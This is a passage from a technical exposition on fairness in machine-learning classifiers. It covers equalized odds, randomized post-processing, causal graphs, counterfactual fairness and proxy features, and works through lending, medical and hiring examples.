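
Three feature values are enough only if D₁ and D₀ are multiples of each other or one of them is zero, as in the savings example. With four or more values, the two differences can no longer span everything, and an informative blind rule exists unless G lies in their span by coincidence. Here is a case in which it takes a lottery to find one:

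| Value of X | Group 0, Y = 1 | Group 1, Y = 1 | Group 0, Y = 0 | Group 1, Y = 0 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 4 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.5 |

The only blind deterministic rules that satisfy equalized odds here are the constant ones, but a randomized rule can satisfy it without being constant. If the lender accepts everyone with value 1, tosses a fair coin for each applicant with value 2 and rejects the rest, the true positive rate is 0.55 in both groups and the false positive rate is 0.25 in both.

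The coin toss is an odd way to find people who will repay. Value 2 doesn't help predict repayment in either group, while value 3 is mildly favourable in group 1, yet the coin toss gives a chance only to people with value 2. It does so because value 2 is more common in group 0, which makes up for value 1 being more common in group 1. The rule therefore uses value 2 as a proxy for group, even though group is not one of its inputs.

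*Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Multiple Sensitive Features* (Yang, Huang and Chang, 2025) derives the most accurate rule under several fairness constraints, including for predictors that cannot use the sensitive attribute. The rule compares a person's probability of Y = 1 with a threshold that depends on how likely that person is to belong to each combination of group and outcome. The developer needs data on group membership to construct such a rule.

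### Post-processing with the group in view

The post-processing method of Hardt and colleagues takes a finished predictor and randomly changes some of its decisions, with probabilities that depend on the group. It remains a standard tool for equalizing error rates (*Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior*, 2026). For two groups and a yes-or-no decision, it needs only four numbers, the probabilities of final acceptance in each group for people the predictor accepted and for people it rejected. It doesn't require retraining or access to the features. But it must know each person's group, so the resulting predictor is not attribute-blind, and the law may restrict its use.

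Each group can be plotted as a point (FPR, TPR), as on a ROC curve. Keeping every decision leaves the group at its point, and reversing every decision moves it to (1 − FPR, 1 − TPR). Rejecting everyone puts it at (0, 0), and accepting everyone puts it at (1, 1). A decision-maker who mixes these four policies at random can move the group to any point in the parallelogram with these four corners, but to no point outside it.

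Equalized odds requires both groups to have the same true positive rate and the same false positive rate, so the rule must lie where the two parallelograms overlap. Both are centred at (1/2, 1/2). If the original decision is informative in each group, both parallelograms contain a small disc around that centre, and half of the disc lies above the diagonal, where the true positive rate exceeds the false positive rate. An informative rule that satisfies equalized odds therefore exists, as Tang and Zhang prove in another theorem. If the original decision carries no information about the outcome in one of the groups, that group's parallelogram shrinks to the diagonal, and only uninformative rules satisfy equalized odds.

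The expected loss is also linear in the four probabilities, so standard software can quickly find the best choice by solving a small linear program.

In van Rooyen's example, a lender who sees the group can follow the signal in group 1 and reverse it for a random 10% of people in group 0. Both groups then have a true positive rate of 0.9 and a false positive rate of 0.1. The error rate is 10%, compared with 50% for the best blind rule.

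The same method works on the unmirrored data. The lender first accepts X = 1 in group 0 and X = 0 in group 1. The false and true positive rates are then (0.4, 0.6) for group 0 and (0.3, 0.8) for group 1, which is better on both. Group 0's point lies inside group 1's parallelogram, so the lender can leave group 0's decisions unchanged and move group 1 to the same point. It does this by keeping a random 68% of the acceptances in group 1 and accepting a random 28% of the people it had rejected there. This rule is correct 60% of the time, and no rule that satisfies equalized odds on these data does better.

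Tang and Zhang trained classifiers on samples of 500 people from this distribution. Without a fairness constraint, accuracy was 0.71 and the largest gap in error rates was 1.0, the maximum possible, because the most accurate rule accepts everyone in group 0 and rejects everyone in group 1. A deterministic method designed to reduce the gap lowered it to 0.34, with an accuracy of 0.55. A randomized method that built the constraint into training lowered it to 0.03, with an accuracy of 0.54. Randomization thus removed most of the remaining gap while reducing accuracy by only 0.01, though a constant rule would be right half the time.

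The same idea works for scores. If the groups' ROC curves cross, a lender can choose a threshold for each group that puts it at the crossing. Otherwise, Hardt and colleagues use two thresholds in at least one group. The lender rejects people below the lower threshold, accepts people above the upper one and draws lots for those in between. This lets a group reach points below its own curve, and the best common points lie along the lowest of the groups' curves. Equal opportunity only requires equal true positive rates, which one threshold per group can achieve without a lottery.

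Post-processing can lose more accuracy than equalized odds requires, depending on the score it starts from. Hardt and colleagues prove that no extra accuracy is lost if it starts from the ideal score, the true probability of Y = 1 given the features and the group. Among people with the same ideal score and the same group, the remaining features give no further information about the outcome. A post-processed rule can therefore imitate any predictor that satisfies equalized odds by drawing a random set of features from people with the same score and group, then applying the predictor to those features. For a score that is only close to ideal, they bound the extra loss by a multiple of its distance from the ideal score.

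A yes-or-no decision contains less information. Tang and Zhang show that post-processing such a decision can do no better than training a randomized classifier on all the features with equalized odds as a constraint, and may do worse, because post-processing must treat everyone with the same group and decision alike. Woodworth (2017), in *Learning Non-Discriminatory Predictors*, found that post-processing can be far from optimal and concluded that developers should build the constraint into learning. In Tang and Zhang's comparison of methods on real data, however, post-processing had the smallest violation of equalized odds, but not the lowest error.

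### Who bears the cost

In the unmirrored data, post-processing leaves group 0 unchanged and achieves equalized odds by making the predictor worse for group 1, the group it served better. In group 1, the share of repayers who get a loan falls from 80% to 60%, and the share of non-repayers who get one rises from 30% to 40%.

*The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (2023) calls this "levelling down" and points out that it does not directly benefit the group with the worse performance. Hardt and colleagues reasonably argue that the lender's own losses give it a reason to improve its predictions, but this depends on the lender being able to get better data. Until it has such data, the lender refuses 32% of the repayers in group 1 whom it would otherwise have accepted, and nobody in group 0 gains a loan as a result.

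Using a lottery raises a separate objection, since it treats similar people differently. Small, Sokol and colleagues (2023), in *Equalised Odds Is Not Equal Individual Odds*, applied the two-threshold method to American credit scores. White applicants with scores of 25 and 49.5 on the dataset's scale both had a 50% chance of a loan, although the applicant at 25 was 6.6 times as likely to default. A white applicant at 24.5 had no chance, although their risk of default was only 3% higher than at 25. Some black applicants had a 97.2% chance, which no white applicant had, and no black applicant had a 50% chance.

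Small and colleagues propose replacing the flat odds between the thresholds with a curve that rises continuously with the score. They report that this keeps the error rates equal and preserves accuracy. The change seems a clear improvement because it removes the jumps in the odds and gives applicants with better scores better odds. But two applicants with identical files can still receive different answers, and the curve still depends on the group.

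An applicant can also exploit the lottery by applying again. Tang and Zhang describe a client who scores between the two thresholds and asks the bank to rerun the model until it approves the loan. With a 50% chance each time, seven in eight such clients would succeed within three attempts. If everyone did this, the lower threshold would become the only one, and the error rates would generally be unequal again. A bank can prevent this by drawing once for each applicant and keeping the result, but the applicant could still try another bank that uses the same method.

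## Which causal structures satisfy the condition

Class-conditional independence guarantees equal error rates for every blind predictor, but whether a feature satisfies it is hard to judge directly. People more often know what causes what, for example that pneumonia changes a chest X-ray or that income affects whether someone repays a loan. We can use a causal graph to work out from such knowledge which variables are independent.

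### Reading independence from a graph

A causal graph has a node for each variable and an arrow from each variable to the ones it directly affects, with no directed cycles. Each variable is a function of random noise and the variables with arrows into it. A path between two variables is any route that follows arrows in either direction.

In a chain, the arrows run in one direction, as in rain → wet road → skid. Rain makes skids more likely, but once we know that a road is wet, whether rain or a burst pipe wet it doesn't change the chance of a skid. In a fork, one variable affects two others, as in school absences ← flu → hospital admissions. Absences and admissions both rise in an outbreak, but among weeks with the same amount of flu they are unrelated. In a collider, two variables affect a third, as in flat battery → car won't start ← empty tank. The two faults are unrelated across all cars,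 but among cars that won't start, a flat battery is more likely if the tank is full.

"Conditioning on" the middle variable means looking only at cases where it has the same value. This removes the dependence between the outer two variables in a chain or a fork and creates one in a collider. D-separation extends this to whole graphs. A path is blocked if we condition on the middle variable of a chain or fork along it, or if it contains a collider and we condition on neither the collider nor anything it affects. If every path between two variables is blocked, they are independent given the variables we conditioned on.

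If some path is open, the two variables are usually dependent, but effects can cancel exactly. In Tang and Zhang's linear model, for instance, a blind predictor satisfies equalized odds only if two products of coefficients happen to be equal. Faithfulness is the assumption that no such cancellation occurs.

### Five structures

To check for class-conditional independence, we condition on Y and look for open paths between A and X. In the table, S indicates whether a person enters the data.

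| Structure | Example | Does the condition hold? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A → Y → X | Group affects who has a disease, and the disease affects a test | Yes |
| A → S ← Y → X | Group and disease both affect who appears in the records | Yes |
| A → X ← Y | Sex and pneumonia both affect a chest X-ray | Generally not |
| A → X → Y | Group affects income, and income affects repayment | Generally not |
| A → Y ← X | Group and feature are separate causes of the outcome | Generally not |

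When A affects X only through Y, conditioning on Y blocks the path from A to X. The same is true if A and Y only share a cause, such as the region where people live, because the path still passes through Y.

This structure suits diagnosis better than forecasting, because a disease can cause a test result but next year's accident can't cause this year's driving record. More plausibly, recklessness causes both. If group affects recklessness, the path from group through recklessness to the driving record does not pass through the accident outcome Y, so conditioning on Y does not block it. If group also affects accidents in some other way, such as through distance driven, then Y is a collider between group and recklessness, and conditioning on it links them. The driving record that Hardt and colleagues use as an example therefore meets the condition only if Y captures everything about people's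 driving that connects group to the record.

Selection can create a correlation between A and Y without violating the condition. Anthis and Veitch (2023), in *Causal Context Connects Counterfactual Fairness to Robust Prediction and Group Fairness*, give the example of laboratory records, in which sick people and people of higher socioeconomic status are more likely to appear. Suppose that 20% of each group has a disease. In group 0, 80% of diseased people and 40% of healthy people have laboratory work done. In group 1, which has worse access to care, the figures are 60% and 10%. With 1,000 people in each group, the records contain these numbers:

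| | Group 0 | Group 1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Diseased | 160 | 120 |
| Healthy | 320 | 80 |
| Base rate in the records | 33% | 60% |

The base rates are equal in the population but differ in the records. Even so, the diseased people in each group's records are a random sample of that group's diseased people. A test that detects 80% of a group's diseased people in the population will therefore detect 80% of those in the records, and the same reasoning applies to false positives. In the graph, using only the records conditions on S, which opens the collider, but conditioning on Y still blocks the path.

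This no longer works if selection depends on the features. If doctors order lab tests because of a symptom that the predictor also uses, and group also affects access, the path A → S ← X is open and doesn't pass through Y.

When A directly affects a feature, conditioning on other variables cannot block that path. Makar and D'Amour (2022) study this problem with chest X-rays in *Fairness and robustness in anti-causal prediction*, where "anti-causal" means that the outcome causes the features. In their example, sex and pneumonia both influence the image. They assume that some part of the image, X*, carries all the signs of pneumonia and that sex does not affect it. A predictor that uses only X* satisfies equalized odds. A predictor that uses the whole image may violate it, because the visible signs of sex help predict pneumonia when the two are correlated.

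In this setting, Makar and D'Amour also prove that if a predictor's scores satisfy equalized odds, its average loss stays the same when the correlation between sex and pneumonia changes, as long as the overall share of patients with pneumonia does not. Among people with pneumonia, and also among healthy people, the average loss is the same for men and women, so the share of men in either group doesn't matter. The assumption about X* isn't always realistic. Heart conditions look very different in the electrocardiograms of children and adults, so there may be no part of the signal that shows the disease independently of age.

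Equalized odds can also fail when the features cause the outcome. Suppose that 60% of group 0 and 30% of group 1 have a high income, and that 90% of high earners and 50% of low earners repay, whatever their group. If a lender accepts only high earners, the true positive rate is 73% in group 0 and 44% in group 1, and the false positive rates are 23% and 8%. Group affects repayment only through income, but equalized odds still fails because a larger share of the people who repay have low incomes in group 1 than in group 0.

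When A and X are separate causes of Y, Y is a collider, and conditioning on it makes A and X dependent. The example of two independent coins that jointly determine the outcome has this structure.

### Counterfactual fairness

In *Counterfactual Fairness*, Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017) propose a criterion that uses the causal model directly. A predictor f is counterfactually fair if each person would have received the same decision had their sensitive attribute been different. That is, f(X(a)) = f(X(a′)) for all a and a′, where X(a) denotes the features a person would have had with attribute a.

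Blindness is weaker, because it only requires the decision to stay the same when only the attribute changes. Suppose income in thousands of dollars is 40 plus individual noise in group 0 and 30 plus the same noise in group 1. An applicant from group 1 who earns 45 has a noise term of 15, so she would have earned 55 in group 0. A blind lender with a cut-off of 50 rejects her but would have accepted her in group 0.

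A predictor is counterfactually fair if it uses only features that A does not affect. Fawkes and Evans (2023) prove in *Results on Counterfactual Invariance* that these are the only counterfactually fair predictors in almost all causal models with discrete variables. So if A affects every feature, as many people argue race does, only constant predictors are counterfactually fair in almost all of these models.

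A predictor can satisfy equalized odds without being counterfactually fair, even in the simplest structure that satisfies the condition. Suppose group (A) affects who gets a disease (Y), and the disease affects a test result. A decision based on the test has equal error rates, but it isn't counterfactually fair, because some people who have the disease would not have had it in the other group, and their test results would have been different. The two criteria can agree only if A does not cause Y.

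Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, proved that under the anti-causal graph, counterfactual fairness implies equalized odds. If the features cause the outcome instead, and A and Y share a cause but selection plays no part, it implies demographic parity. Anthis and Veitch extended this to a theorem about when the criteria are equivalent. Let X* be the part of the features that A does not affect. They assume faithfulness, and that nothing in the model causes A. They also assume that the association between A and Y is "purely spurious", which means

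Y ⊥ X | X*, A.

Once we know X* and the group, the remaining features must give no further information about the outcome. This rules out the lending example, where income depends on group and also causes repayment.

Under these assumptions, counterfactual fairness is equivalent to equalized odds exactly when every path between X* and A either is blocked by a variable other than Y or is open and passes through Y. A counterfactually fair predictor uses only X*, so it satisfies equalized odds if X* ⊥ A | Y. Conditioning on Y closes the open paths that pass through it and leaves the others blocked. Open paths that avoid Y would stay open, and paths on which Y is the only collider would become open, so the theorem excludes both.

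The laboratory records meet the theorem's conditions because group and disease are linked only through selection. If group instead distorts how the outcome is recorded, counterfactual fairness coincides with demographic parity. If selection depends on the features, counterfactual fairness coincides with a form of calibration.

The implication from equalized odds back to counterfactual fairness depends heavily on faithfulness. Suppose a test is positive for 80% of diseased people in both groups. Everyone might have had the same result in the other group, or 60% might test positive in either group, 20% only in group 0 and 20% only in group 1. In the second case, the true positive rate is still 80% in both groups, but 40% of diseased people would have received a different result in the other group. Fawkes and Evans use a similar construction to prove that independence conditions put no bound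 on how many people's decisions would change.

The faithfulness assumption rules out such cases as coincidences, which is reasonable for relationships that nobody designed. But a developer who adjusts a predictor until the error rates match is deliberately producing a cancellation. Anthis and Veitch suggest that developers could enforce counterfactual fairness with existing tools for equalizing error rates. This seems to be the weakest part of their argument. Post-processing, for example, equalizes error rates by making decisions that depend explicitly on group.

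### A counterfactually fair predictor and a merely blind one

Anthis and Veitch tested their theorem on the Adult dataset, a standard benchmark for predicting income. They gave each record a simulated attribute A, with half the records in each group. Where A = 1, they changed the recorded race to "Other" with probability 0.8, so that A affected one of the features. They then made three biased versions of the data and trained a counterfactually fair predictor on each.

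| Bias in the data | Demographic-parity gap | Equalized-odds gap |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Selection on the outcome | 0.132 | −0.002 |
| Selection on the features | 0.143 | 0.079 |
| Biased recording of the outcome | −0.001 | 0.091 |

In the experiment, the equalized-odds gap nearly vanishes only under selection on the outcome, as the theorem predicts. But the researchers simulated both the attribute and the bias, so the result doesn't show how often real data have the structure the theorem requires.

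To build the predictor, they first trained a model f on the features and the attribute together. They then averaged its predictions for both values of the attribute:

f_CF(X) = P(A = 0) × f(X, 0) + P(A = 1) × f(X, 1).

The averaged predictor doesn't take anyone's group as input, so it is attribute-blind when in use. But it differs from a predictor trained on the features alone. In the biased data, A is correlated with the outcome, and the race entry "Other" predicts A well, so a model trained without A can use that entry as a proxy. A model trained with A already has the group, and if the association is purely spurious, the entry adds no information about the outcome. Averaging then removes the effect of A without making the model rely on the proxy.

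Anthis and Veitch also trained a predictor that was only blind, but they report only its accuracy, so the gap of −0.002 is not evidence about blindness. Under selection on the outcome, the blind predictor was right 86.9% of the time on the biased data, compared with 86.1% for the counterfactually fair one. On the original data without selection, the figures were 86.5% and 86.6%.

### Splitting a gap by its causes

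Two predictors can have the same gap in error rates for different reasons, and the reasons can matter in law. In *McCleskey v. Kemp* (1987), the US Supreme Court held that a disparity between racial groups was not enough to prove discrimination. *Equality of Opportunity in Classification* (Zhang and Bareinboim, 2018) splits gaps in error rates into direct, indirect and spurious parts. Its example is COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to predict whether defendants will reoffend. In the paper's model, race affects prior convictions and is correlated with characteristics it does not cause, such as age.

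Consider defendants who will not reoffend, and suppose the classifier wrongly flags 20% of the white ones and 40% of the Black ones. We can get from one figure to the other in three steps, with invented numbers:

| Whom the classifier judges | False positive rate | Change |
| --- | --- | --- |
| White defendants as they are | 20% | |
| The same people, with race entered as Black | 26% | 6 points, direct |
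| The same, with the prior convictions they would have had if Black | 35% | 9 points, indirect |
| Actual Black defendants | 40% | 5 points, spurious |

The three changes add up to the whole gap for any classifier and causal model. Taking the steps in another order also gives a valid split, but the parts may have different sizes. The spurious part comes from characteristics that race does not affect, such as age. It can exist even if race and age are unrelated in the population. If both affect reoffending, reoffending is a collider, and race and age will be correlated among people who do not reoffend.

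If race isn't an input, changing the race entry doesn't change the prediction, so the direct part is zero. Zhang and Bareinboim prove this in general. But the indirect and spurious parts can still be nonzero after race is removed, and they may even grow if the retrained classifier relies more on prior convictions.

The same total gap can be direct, indirect or spurious. Zhang and Bareinboim imagine data in which race, prior convictions and a third characteristic always take the same value. A classifier that uses any one of them alone has the largest possible gap in false positive rates, but the gap is entirely direct if it uses race, entirely indirect if it uses convictions and entirely spurious if it uses the third characteristic.

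Reducing the total gap can also make one part of it larger. On synthetic data, Zhang and Bareinboim trained a classifier to halve the total gap, from −0.476 to −0.238, while accuracy stayed at 90.4%. But the direct part, which had the opposite sign to the total, rose from 0.381 to 0.620 and so offset more of the other parts. When they instead halved all three parts, the total was again −0.238 and accuracy was 90.1%. A blind classifier has no direct part, so it can't offset its other parts this way.

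An auditor can measure the direct part in the table by rerunning the classifier on the same files with the race entry changed. The indirect part is harder to measure because it depends on the convictions people would have had if their race were different. Zhang and Bareinboim's estimation method doesn't apply to classifiers that use prior convictions in the COMPAS model, because prior convictions also affect reoffending. They therefore dropped that feature and trained a classifier with a direct part of −0.001. Its accuracy was 72.1%, compared with 74.6% for an unconstrained classifier that used all the features. *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment* (2025) develops an algorithm for counterfactual measures that the data do not fully determine.

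### Two causal stories with the same data

Choosing the right graph requires knowledge from outside the data. Hardt and colleagues show this with two scenarios. In both, the group A and the outcome Y are each either 1 or −1, and the two groups are the same size.

In the driving-record scenario, the causal structure is A → Y → D. The probability of outcome y in group a is 1/(1 + e^(−2ay)), so 88% of one group and 12% of the other have Y = 1. The driving record D equals Y plus standard normal noise. The most accurate score is R = A + D, which raises or lowers a person's score based on their group.

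In the wealth scenario, group A affects wealth W, which affects outcome Y (A → W → Y). In group a, W is drawn from a normal distribution with variance 1, whose mean is a + 1 with probability 1/(1 + e^(−2a)) and a − 1 otherwise. The probability of outcome y at wealth w is 1/(1 + e^(−2wy)). The most accurate score is R = W, which ignores the group.

These scores have the same joint distribution with group and outcome. In the driving-record scenario, A + D has mean a + 1 when Y = 1 and a − 1 when Y = −1, so within each group it is distributed exactly like wealth. By Bayes' rule,

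P(Y = y | A = a, R = r) ∝ e^(ay) × e^((r − a)y) = e^(ry).

The base rate contributes the factor e^(ay), and the normal distribution of the driving record contributes e^((r − a)y). The group a cancels in their product, so the probability of y is 1/(1 + e^(−2ry)), the same as in the wealth scenario.

Subtracting A from the most accurate score gives a score that satisfies equalized odds in both scenarios. With a threshold of zero, the error rates are these:

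| Score | True positive rate, A = 1 and A = −1 | False positive rate, A = 1 and A = −1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Most accurate score, R | 98%, 50% | 50%, 2% |
| Corrected score, R − A | 84%, 84% | 16%, 16% |

No test that uses only decisions or scores, groups and outcomes can tell the scenarios apart, and this includes tests of error rates. But the scenarios differ in which score ignores the group. In the driving-record scenario, the corrected score is the driving record alone, while the most accurate score has to use the group. In the wealth scenario, the most accurate score ignores the group, while the corrected score has to subtract the group variable from wealth.

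Data on the features would not settle the causal direction. Hardt and colleagues point out that we can construct a joint distribution of all the variables, with W = A + D, that is compatible with either direction. Knowing what the features mean helps, for example that applicants had their wealth before they took out the loan. Hardt and colleagues conclude that neither satisfying nor violating equalized odds proves whether a predictor is fair.

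### Counterfactuals about race

Counterfactual criteria also assume that we know what it would mean for someone's attribute to be different. Anthis and Veitch describe Bob, a hypothetical Black defendant whom a court considers high-risk. If Bob were white, his parents might be white, and his grandparents might be too. He might have grown up in the same majority-Black neighbourhood or somewhere else, with a different education and income. They note that the literature has no settled answer, and they do not try to give one. Sex raises a similar problem. Makhlouf, Zhioua and Palamidessi (2020), in *Survey on Causal-based Machine Learning Fairness Notions*, point out that we would have to go back in time and change a job applicant's sex to see what decision she would have received as a man.

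Whether a predictor passes the test can depend on which counterfactual we choose. Suppose a predictor uses Bob's address. If we imagine only that officials perceive him as white, his address stays the same, and so does the decision. If we imagine that he was born to white parents, his address may change, and the same predictor may fail. The split into direct and indirect parts has the same difficulty, since someone has to specify which convictions Bob would have had.

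This objection doesn't affect equalized odds or class-conditional independence, which only compare distributions among actual people. Makhlouf and colleagues note that the arrows in a graph can also have a purely probabilistic interpretation. Someone who rejects counterfactuals about race can therefore still use a graph to state which variables are independent, and apply d-separation as usual to determine whether error rates will be equal. They can't use such a graph to determine how Bob would have fared as a white man.

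## Proxies and biased measurements when the labels are fair

If group directly affects a feature, a blind predictor that uses the feature can have unequal error rates even when group has nothing to do with the outcome. *Why Fair Labels Can Yield Unfair Predictions* (Ashurst, Carey and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a music course. A model predicts who will pass the final test, using only the result of an initial test. Half the women and half the men have high musical aptitude. Of these, 95% pass the final test, compared with 5% of everyone else. Among people with high aptitude, all the men pass the initial test, but only 90% of the women do. Among people with low aptitude, 5% of each sex pass it.

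With 4,000 women and 4,000 men, the expected counts are these:

| Initial test | Women, passed final | Women, failed final | Men, passed final | Men, failed final |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Passed | 1,715 | 185 | 1,905 | 195 |
| Failed | 285 | 1,815 | 95 | 1,805 |
| Total | 2,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 |

The most accurate rule predicts a pass for everyone who passed the initial test. Its true positive rate is 0.858 for women and 0.953 for men, and its false positive rate is 0.093 for women and 0.098 for men. The base rate is 50% for both sexes, so it can't explain the gap.

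The causal structure is sex → initial test ← aptitude → final test. Conditioning on the final result doesn't block the arrow from sex to the initial test, so class-conditional independence fails. If the model could use aptitude itself, the true positive rate would be 0.95 and the false positive rate 0.05 for both sexes. The problem is how the initial test measures aptitude, and withholding sex from the model doesn't fix that.

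### Gaps that the predictor adds

To measure how much a predictor adds to the gap already present in the outcomes, Ashurst and colleagues compare two differences in averages. For any quantity V, let

gap(V) = E(V | A = 1) − E(V | A = 0).

Introduced total variation is |gap(Ŷ)| − |gap(Y)|. Despite its name, it is a difference between averages, not the total variation distance between distributions. In the music example, the model predicts a pass for 47.5% of women and 52.5% of men, but women and men actually pass at equal rates, so the introduced total variation is 0.05.

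Equalized odds rules out a positive value when the outcome and the decision are both yes-or-no. The groups then share the same TPR and FPR, so the earlier formula for a group's acceptance rate, p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR with p as the base rate, gives

gap(Ŷ) = (p₁ − p₀) × (TPR − FPR).

The second factor lies between −1 and 1, so the gap in decisions can't be larger than p₁ − p₀, the gap in outcomes. The proof also works for scores between 0 and 1, with the mean scores among people with Y = 1 and Y = 0 in place of the two rates.

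When the error rates differ, the gap in decisions has two more terms:

gap(Ŷ) = (p₁ − p₀)(TPR₁ − FPR₁) + p₀(TPR₁ − TPR₀) + (1 − p₀)(FPR₁ − FPR₀).

The introduced total variation therefore can't exceed the larger of the two gaps in error rates. In the music example, the first term is zero and the other two give 0.5 × 0.095 + 0.5 × 0.005 = 0.05. The selection gap is thus 5 points, although the gap among the people who will pass is 9.5 points.

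For variables with more than two values, Ashurst and colleagues use mutual information, written I, which is zero exactly when two variables are independent:

I(Ŷ; A) − I(Y; A) = I(Ŷ; A | Y) − I(Y; A | Ŷ).

This follows from splitting the information that Y and Ŷ jointly carry about A in two orders. Under equalized odds, the first term on the right is zero, so the decision can't carry more information about the group than the outcome does.

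The converse fails, because a predictor can narrow the gap between groups and still violate equalized odds. In the earlier two-coin example, the gap is 40 percentage points in outcomes and zero in decisions, so the introduced total variation is −0.4, yet the error rates differ between groups. An auditor who finds a narrower gap therefore still has to check equalized odds separately.

### When accurate training creates a gap

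A predictor can also turn a small difference in outcomes into a large one in decisions. Suppose 80% of male applicants for a job have a degree in maths and 20% in statistics, while for women the figures are reversed. On a hiring test, 51% of mathematicians and 49% of statisticians pass, so the pass rates are 50.6% for men and 49.4% for women. If a model is given only the degree and minimizes mistakes, it predicts that every mathematician will pass and every statistician will fail. It therefore predicts a pass for 80% of men and 20% of women, with true positive rates of 81% and 21%.

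If the model instead gives a probability and minimizes squared error, it assigns mathematicians 0.51 and statisticians 0.49. The average scores then differ by 0.012, as do the pass rates. Equalized odds still fails, but only slightly.

A badly trained predictor can introduce a gap almost anywhere, so Ashurst and colleagues ask when the best possible predictor would introduce one. They give two criteria, which one can check on a causal graph using d-separation. The first applies to any measure of loss and requires a feature that depends on group and that also helps predict the outcome once the other features are known. If a graph has no such feature, some optimal predictor introduces no gap. If it has one, then for some probability distributions compatible with the graph, every optimal predictor introduces a gap.

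The second criterion concerns losses, such as squared error, for which the best prediction is the expected outcome. It adds that the predictor must not have A and that knowing A would help it. To see why, take the average prediction in group a:

E(Ŷ | a) = E(E(Y | X) | a) = E(E(Y | X, a) | a) = E(Y | a).

The middle step is valid if A is among the features or adds nothing to them. Each group's average prediction then equals its average outcome, so the predictor introduces no gap. The hiring example meets only the first criterion, because sex affects the result only through the degree. The music example meets both, because a failed initial test is weaker evidence of low aptitude for a woman than for a man.

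Meeting a criterion shows only that a gap is possible. To see how often one occurs, Ashurst and colleagues generated 1,000 random six-variable models for each criterion. Introduced total variation exceeded 0.01 in 20% of the models that met the first criterion, with a loss that counts mistakes, and in 16% of those that met the second, with a squared-error-type loss. The gap therefore doesn't require carefully chosen numbers. I wouldn't read the percentages as estimates for real lending or hiring, where the probabilities aren't drawn at random. They may also understate violations of equalized odds, which can occur without any introduced total variation.

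### Giving the predictor the sensitive attribute

The same equation suggests a remedy, which is to give the predictor A. Under squared error, the optimal predictor then never introduces a gap in average scores. For the music course, the stated probabilities give these scores:

| Initial test | Everyone, sex withheld | Women, sex included | Men, sex included |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Passed | 0.905 | 0.903 | 0.907 |
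| Failed | 0.095 | 0.136 | 0.050 |

The table in Ashurst and colleagues' paper appears to contain two misprints. It gives 0.01 instead of 0.050 for men who failed, which would make the average scores unequal. It also gives 0.703 for women who passed when sex is withheld, but the paper's text gives 0.905.

Including sex removes the gap in average scores, but it doesn't produce equalized odds:

| Mean score (women, men) | Sex withheld | Sex included |
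| --- | --- | --- |
| Everyone | 0.480, 0.520 | 0.500, 0.500 |
| People who pass the final test | 0.790, 0.867 | 0.793, 0.866 |
| People who fail the final test | 0.170, 0.174 | 0.207, 0.134 |

The remedy moves the predictor further from equalized odds. The gap among people who pass the final test hardly changes, but the gap among people who fail it grows from 0.004 to 0.073. The predictor equalizes the overall averages mostly by raising the scores of women who will fail and lowering those of men who will fail.

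A person's sex helps the model interpret the initial result, but only a better measurement could show which of the women who failed have high aptitude.

If the course accepts everyone with a score above 0.5, the remedy doesn't change who is accepted, because the same people score above 0.5 as before. Ashurst and colleagues note that accepting each person with a probability equal to their score would preserve the equal averages. But the true positive rates would be 0.793 and 0.866, and the false positive rates 0.207 and 0.134. Their result is more useful when the prediction is itself an amount, such as an insurance payout.

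Women who passed the initial test also receive a lower score, 0.903 instead of 0.905, and Ashurst and colleagues concede that those with high aptitude may find this unfair.

Post-processing can achieve equalized odds here by rejecting a random 10% of the men who passed the initial test and accepting about 0.5% of the men who failed it. This gives men the same error rates as women but doesn't improve any woman's prediction.

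### Harmful proxies and legitimate evidence

The initial test measures something relevant poorly, but a feature can also do harm by acting as a proxy for something relevant that isn't among the model's inputs. Ashurst and colleagues describe a model trained to predict human reviewers' résumé scores from the applicant's degree alone. Maths and statistics degrees are equally valuable, and each earns 5 points. Suppose the reviewers also reward coding experience, which is relevant to the job, and that this adds 1 point for men and subtracts 1 for women on average. If 80% of mathematicians are men and 80% of statisticians are women, the model that minimizes squared error gives mathematicians 5.6 and statisticians 4.4.

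The model scores applicants with a statistics degree 1.2 points lower, although their degree is worth just as much. Introduced total variation doesn't reveal this, because the average gap between men and women shrinks from 2 points in the reviewers' scores to 0.72 in the model's. Ashurst and colleagues therefore also compare the effect that sex has through the degree, which is 0.72 points in the model's scores and zero in the reviewers'. Letting the model use sex would remove the penalty on statistics, but the model would then give every man 6 and every woman 4. Letting it use each applicant's coding experience would solve the problem without using sex.

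*Now You See Me Now You Don't* (Sharma, 2026) cites a Federal Reserve definition under which a feature is a proxy if it predicts the outcome only through its association with group. The degree in the résumé example is a proxy under this definition, since it predicts nothing among men or among women. Income in a lending model is not a proxy, because high earners repay more often within each group. The initial music test is not one either, because it predicts the final result for both sexes. The definition therefore counts income and the music test as legitimate evidence, but both can still lead to unequal error rates.

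Sharma objects that the definition makes a feature's status depend on what the model predicts, and proposes a test that looks only at how strongly the feature reveals group. The test divides the feature's values into regions and finds the one with the largest share of group members. It flags the feature if that share is at least

T = Bπ / (1 − π + Bπ),

where π is the group's share of the whole population. B is the strength of evidence required, meaning the factor by which being in that region multiplies the odds of belonging to the group. A fixed cut-off of 95% would require B = 19 for a group that makes up half the population, but about 614 for a group that makes up 3%. It would therefore miss most proxies for small groups.

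Searching a feature's values region by region also finds proxies that an average over all the values would miss. In one of Sharma's simulations, the correlation between the feature and group membership is only 0.02, but the group makes up 91% of the most revealing tenth of the feature's values, compared with 20% of the population.

What the test can't do is separate harm from evidence. In Californian census data, it flagged education as a proxy for the category "some other race", which makes up about 12% of the people in the data but at least 29% of those without a high-school diploma. The model's task was to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000, and education is plainly relevant to that. Sharma would alter such a feature by training instead of deleting it, and leaves the required strength of evidence to the user. Lenders accept credit scores even though these differ between groups,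 and Sharma suggests using such agreed features as a reference point. (Sharma works for the lending company Upstart, which funded the research and has patents pending on the methods.)

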